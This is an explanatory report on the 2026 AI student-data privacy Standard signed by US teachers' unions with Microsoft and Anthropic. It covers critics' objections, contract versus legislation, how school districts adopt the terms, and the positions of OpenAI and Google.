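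Some teachers worry about AI but still support working with the companies. Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, told Sparks in May that she warns students they will never develop critical thinking if they rely on AI for it. But she agreed with Weingarten that the union needed to work with the companies, because her students use AI anyway. *An Uncomfortable Union*, a critique of the Academy written before the Standard, rejects that compromise and argues that there is no ethical way to use AI in education, an objection that no contract could resolve.

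The AFT and Fairplay disagree mainly about older students and are closer on younger children. Weingarten said in May that classroom technology had been "a huge experiment on kids", and her union wants student-facing AI out of elementary schools.

A school system can also have both a pause and privacy terms, as Mulgrew wants in New York. Teachers there may still plan lessons with AI during the moratorium, and a pause for students doesn't protect what those teachers type. It also doesn't cover data that companies collected before it began, but the Standard's training ban does.

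Golin also told Gecker he worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use the tool. This is plausible, since Spelhaug said the Standard was an opportunity to address sceptics' concerns, and Microsoft would probably welcome it if reassured districts then bought more AI. It is too early to know whether any district has approved a product for this reason.

A district can guard against the mistake by judging a tool's data terms and its classroom results separately. For instance, the district's lawyers could approve the terms in October, while teachers try the tool in a few classes until spring and compare the results with those of similar classes that don't use it.

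Golin also warned that students who use AI in class all day may continue at home, where they are likely to have no protections. The Standard does not cover personal accounts. But many students would use chatbots at home even if their schools banned chatbots, so this is an argument for regulating consumer products as well as classroom ones.

### Contract or legislation

Golin feared that the agreement would "hoodwink policymakers into thinking legislation restricting AI use in schools is not needed". If a state senator proposed a bill on student data and AI, Microsoft could testify that every district can already get enforceable terms, and legislators might reject the bill as unnecessary. The company could then give notice and leave the Standard two months later. Weingarten had herself complained in May of the industry's "overwhelming influence that basically stops legislatures from doing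 what they need to do".

Fairplay wants standards that bind the whole industry, enforced by attorneys general and by families, who could sue under a private right of action. This would remove much of the burden that a contract puts on schools. Under a contract, a district with one technology manager would have to notice a violation, collect the evidence and pay a lawyer to bring a claim against Microsoft. A state attorney general could bring one case on behalf of every affected district.

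A law could also apply to companies that refuse to sign. Golin told Gecker that the standards would be effective only if all AI companies joined, and noted that schools use thousands of AI products from smaller firms. Google, the leading supplier of education technology to US schools, had not signed, although Weingarten had contacted the company before the announcement, hoping it would.

Because the Standard is a voluntary agreement, school districts could not use it against Google in their dispute with the company that autumn. Keierleber reported that Google had told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Around 1 December, 39 Democrats in Congress called for an investigation. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reported that they had written to the Justice Department and the FTC, and that their concerns included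 antitrust law and student safety.

Both sides say the September agreement is not a substitute for law. Weingarten said the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state standards, according to Sparks, and she called on officials to act in her column of 20 September, *AI safety must be the priority* (AFT, 2026). In 2025 the AFT's executive council had also committed the union to seeking its guardrails in state and local legislation. Spelhaug of Microsoft told Keierleber that companies needed to build such standards "until those rules are on the books". Microsoft has committed to less than the union, because the Standard does not require the company to support any bill or stop it from lobbying against one.

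The contract could even make a law easier to pass. Microsoft has agreed to report suspected breaches within 72 hours, so it could hardly tell a legislature that this is impossible. It would also have a commercial reason to want the same rule for its competitors. But legislators might copy the weak parts too, such as the exclusion of general-purpose products or the 180 days allowed for deletion, so they should treat the Standard as a minimum.

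Such a law had poor prospects at the federal level in late 2026. Common Dreams wrote in September that bipartisan AI legislation had failed to pass, even though more than 80% of Americans in an NBC poll thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The two proposals it named, Sanders' moratorium on AI data centres and his bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, are not about schools.

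The Democratic majorities that take office in January will be able to subpoena companies, and Hendrix and Jackson list many technology investigations that members have planned. Passing a law is harder, because it needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Further hearings about AI in schools therefore seem more likely than a federal law before the Standard's first term ends in September 2028.

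States may move faster. By May 2026 at least 38 had restricted or banned mobile phones in schools, according to an Education Week tracker that Sparks cited. A phone ban is simpler than an AI law because it doesn't require defining which products are covered or inspecting a company's training data. But the bans and restrictions show that legislatures will act on classroom technology when they are convinced that it harms children.

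By early December, there was no clear sign that the Standard had weakened that pressure. The Democrats' letter came almost three months after the agreement, though it targeted a company that had not signed. The 2027 state legislative sessions will be a better test, particularly if Microsoft has to take a position on a bill that would make the Standard's terms mandatory.

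## First use by districts and the second signatory, October to December 2026

Since 1 November 2026, any US school district has been able to add the Standard's protections to its agreement with Microsoft. By early December, about two dozen had shown interest, but none appears to have announced adding them. Anthropic had also signed the Standard by then, while OpenAI and Google had not.

### How a district adds the terms

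Districts can add the protections to new or existing agreements "with no contract renegotiation or renewal required", according to Microsoft's fact sheet. Otherwise, a district that signed a three-year agreement in July 2025 would have had to wait until July 2028 to add them, about two months before the Standard's first term ends. THE Journal reports that districts also do not have to buy anything extra.

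The fact sheet doesn't give a form, an address or a department to contact, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a request page. That is a weakness, because the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction published requires a process that is "easy to find and easy to use". For now, a district's best starting point is probably whoever handles its Microsoft account. Taken together, the fact sheet and the agreement suggest these steps:

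1. The district finds its existing contracts with Microsoft, which may include a licensing agreement and a separate data privacy agreement.
2. It asks Microsoft in writing for the Standard's protections. It can do this at any time, and it can ask for terms that go further.
3. The two sides decide whether to put the terms in the privacy agreement, the licensing agreement or an addendum.
4. The district compares Microsoft's wording with the ten principles. Microsoft may use different words, but the terms must "meet or exceed" the Standard's substantive protections.
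5. The district specifies which document controls if two of them conflict.
6. Once the terms are in the agreement, the district can enforce them.

A district could attach such an addendum to a contract like Northshore School District's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024). There is no sign that Northshore has done so.

The agreement sets no deadline for completing a district's request. Microsoft had until 6 December to make the protections available, and it must "work diligently" on each request after that. A district that applied on 1 December therefore couldn't be sure of having the terms by January. The wait matters more for breach notices than for the training ban, which also covers data Microsoft collected earlier. If a breach happened while the request was pending, the district would have to rely on its old terms.

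A district that accepts Microsoft's ready-made wording will probably finish sooner than one that also asks for extras, such as 30 days' notice of new features, because Microsoft has promised to skip renegotiation only for the Standard's own protections. It makes sense for a district to add those protections first and ask for extras at renewal, when it has more leverage.

### Do the terms apply automatically?

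Gioino reported Brad Smith as saying that the protections would take effect on 1 November "whether or not a district takes any action to adopt them". The quoted words are Gioino's paraphrase, and nearly all the other evidence is against it:

- Under the signed text, Microsoft must follow the ten principles for customers that have "opted in", and must offer the protections "upon request".
- The joint announcement from the AFT told districts that they "can incorporate" the protections, and Microsoft's fact sheet told them that they "can add" them.
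- Gioino also wrote that the Standard is enforceable "once written into a district's Microsoft agreement".
- Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*, reported that the terms would be available for new or current contracts.
- The Microsoft change log shows no addition of the Standard to the company's general terms up to 15 November.
- In December, Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft was still counting districts that were interested in adding the terms. That would make little sense if every district already had them.

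Districts therefore have to ask to be covered. In the joint announcement, Smith promised to "extend this agreement to every school district across the country". He most likely meant that the offer would be open to all of them, though a listener could easily take his words to mean automatic coverage.

He may also have meant that Microsoft would handle all schools' data the same way. Even then, a district without the terms in its contract could not enforce them. It could ask Microsoft to confirm Smith's reported statement in writing.

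### About two dozen interested districts

Spelhaug told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had "expressed interest" in adding the terms to their existing contracts, the only public figure on adoption. The article doesn't name the districts. Interest could mean anything from one email to a contract awaiting signature, so it may be that no district has adopted the terms.

The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts, so two dozen is fewer than one in 500. But the offer had been open for only a month. A district's lawyer has to read a 31-page agreement, and a school board that approves contracts may meet only once a month. It is too early to tell from this figure whether districts want the Standard, and the lack of an obvious place to apply probably lowered the number.

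Outsiders may eventually be able to count adoptions without relying on Microsoft. Some districts post their privacy agreements in the Student Data Privacy Consortium's public registry, and New York districts must publish a summary of what each vendor does with student data. But the registry might not include districts that put the terms in their licensing agreements, so a count based on it would probably be too low.

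### The Academy's 25 steps

Before the Academy pilots a covered product with live Covered Data, fully launches it or activates a materially new feature, its privacy officer must confirm all 25 steps listed in Addendum D. A district could copy most of these steps.

| Steps | What the Academy must do | Could a district copy them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Complete the paperwork, list the approved product and uses, and check certificates | Yes, with its own list of products |
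| 4–8 | Review what data the product collects, where it goes and who handles it, and set rules for keeping and deleting it | Yes, if the company supplies a data map |
| 9–11 | Restrict memory, arrange any consent the law requires, and configure the product by grade, age and use | Yes, mostly in the administrator's settings |
| 12–16 | Review evidence on security, privacy and crisis protocols, and test the administrative tools | Partly, because some of the evidence is promised only to the Academy |
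| 17–18 | Confirm that companion features are unavailable and that administrators can disable features that act for students | Yes, with a test account |
| 19–23 | Approve notices, review controls and fairness evidence, train educators and inform families | Yes, but this takes the most staff time |
| 24–25 | Test data export and prepare for the first 72 hours after a breach | Yes |

The checklist binds only the Academy. A district could add the Standard to its contract and turn on a chatbot for every pupil the next day without testing anything. This is legally sensible, since Microsoft and a union can't impose duties on a school board that wasn't part of their negotiations, but it means a lot depends on how careful the district is.

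A district with one technology manager could do several of the most useful checks in an afternoon. The manager could set up an account for a fictional pupil, hold three short chats, delete one and export the rest. The export should be readable and should not include the deleted chat, though this wouldn't prove that the chat was gone from Microsoft's backups. The manager could also use the account to ask the tool to be the pupil's best friend, and then to email a teacher. Step 25 mostly requires a list of names and phone numbers, including a contact who is available on New Year's Eve.

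The security review is harder because even if a small district obtained a summary of a penetration test, it might have nobody who could judge it. The Academy could publish its completed checklist, without anything confidential, so that thousands of districts don't have to repeat the work. It doesn't appear to have done so. The "Done / Date" column is empty in the published agreement, as one would expect in a copy from the day of signing.

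The Academy also lists ten tasks to repeat every year, including confirming that the company has deleted data whose retention period has ended and retraining educators when features change. A district that copied only the first 25 steps would miss the annual tasks.

### Anthropic's agreement

The AFT and UFT announced Anthropic's agreement on Tuesday 10 November. The AFT had created the web page for the announcement the afternoon before. Anthropic's text is 29 pages long and Microsoft's is 31, but both are labelled Version 1.0 and have the same definitions and rules for adoption by districts.

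Anthropic's signing date is less clear. The file name of the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction released suggests 22 October, but that is weak evidence. The two-year term and the 90 days for making the protections available both start at signing, so the 90 days end on 20 January 2027 if Anthropic signed on 22 October, or on 8 February if it signed on 10 November.

*Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reported that the terms took effect on 10 November and apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts. A Taiwanese report, *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準* (何, 2026), said they apply automatically, citing the trade publication Campus Security Today. *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) said the company "will allow districts more contract protections", which sounds more like an option.

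Automatic coverage would be an advantage over Microsoft's version, but Anthropic's adoption rules do not provide for it. Like Microsoft's, they refer to districts that have "opted in" and to protections "upon request". Anthropic may have made a separate promise, or it may be treating every existing customer as having opted in. That would be easier for Anthropic than for Microsoft, because Anthropic has sold to schools for a much shorter time and has one set of K-12 terms to update.

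Anthropic's public-sector addendum also makes it less clear when the Standard takes effect for a district, because it generally delays material changes to the district's terms until renewal. A district would probably not object to getting better privacy terms early, and Anthropic would look foolish if it cited the delay to avoid them. Still, a district should ask for written confirmation that the Standard is part of its agreement, and from what date.

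The AFT announced that the agreement makes the Standard "enforceable in thousands of U.S. K-12 schools" but did not list the schools. Anthropic had offered its public-sector terms for only about ten weeks, but a few large districts could together have thousands of schools. If the figure also includes schools where teachers opened accounts on their own, it is too high, because those teachers have no district agreement that could include the Standard.

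### What the Standard can do in a product for teachers

Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so some of the Standard's protections for students have little effect there. Education Week (2026) reported in July that teachers prove their role with a school email address and a document such as a staff ID or pay stub. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic's principles match Microsoft's.

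| Protection | Effect in Claude for Teachers |
|---|---|
| Settings by grade and age | Almost none, because no student logs in |
| Records of parental consent for children under 13 | Little, though the district must still decide what pupil information teachers may enter |
| Features that act for students off by default | Almost none |
| The same features for every student | None |
| Ban on companion features | Some, because it also protects teachers |
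| Control over memory files | Some, because the tool might save information about a pupil |
| Crisis protocols | Some, because a teacher might paste in an essay that mentions self-harm |

Pupils' data rights are harder to exercise when a tool has memory. Suppose a teacher mentions that a pupil called Maya has dyslexia, and the tool saves this. Maya has the right to see and delete the note, but she has no account and probably doesn't know it exists. Her parents would have to ask the district, which would then have to find the right teacher. It would be simpler for the district to have memory turned off, or to tell teachers not to enter pupils' names.

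何 also reported that human educators must make teaching decisions and any decisions with a major effect on students. When teachers use an AI tool, following this rule depends mostly on them. If a teacher copies Claude's suggested grade into her gradebook without reading the essay, a human has formally made the decision, but the student has not benefited from the rule.

The rules on training, ownership and deletion are more useful here, because teachers may enter class rosters, pupils' essays and their own lesson plans.

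### Microsoft's guide for families

Microsoft published "Understanding AI for Schools" on 2 December, just inside its 90-day deadline. Accounts by Keierleber and THE Journal suggest the guide meets at least part of the requirement.

| Required by 6 December | What the two accounts show |
|---|---|
| An explanation of what the main features do | Included, in plain language |
| A description of administrators' controls | Included |
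| Whether each feature is on or off by default | Not mentioned |
| Answers to common questions | Not mentioned |
| A review of the draft materials with the Academy | Not mentioned |

A short news article could easily leave out a list of default settings, so the last three rows don't show that Microsoft failed to do these things.

Spelhaug wrote in a blog post the same day, "These are not just principles: They are commitments schools can hold us to." This is true of the Standard's data and safety rules, but only for districts that have added them to their contracts, which thousands have not done.

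### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is the only one of the Academy's three corporate funders that has not signed. In September, Education Week (2026) reported that the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten told reporters that both had "expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon. Anthropic gave Fortune a statement supporting the work, while OpenAI had not responded by the time Gioino's article appeared. OpenAI does not appear to have explained its position since then, so it is unclear whether the talks have stalled or are moving slowly.

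The delay is awkward for the Academy. Under the Standard's preamble, companies that can't meet the requirements "are not eligible to serve the Academy", yet teachers used OpenAI's ChatGPT at an Academy workshop in 2025. The Academy could argue that trying a public chatbot in a workshop is different from hiring its maker, or that OpenAI could meet the requirements but hasn't signed. But the Academy would struggle to keep teaching with ChatGPT for long while telling districts to insist on the Standard.

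Microsoft's signature could extend to an OpenAI model that Microsoft supplies inside a covered school tool, but not to a pupil's or teacher's use of ChatGPT itself.

Google had not signed by early December either, and it does not appear to have taken a public position on the Standard. Its dispute with districts that autumn was partly about AI in its search engine. Keierleber reported that Los Angeles school officials had quietly disabled the AI summaries in Google search results on school-issued devices. Signing probably would not have settled the dispute over search, because the Standard excludes general-purpose search. Signing would matter more for AI tools that Google designs mainly for classrooms.
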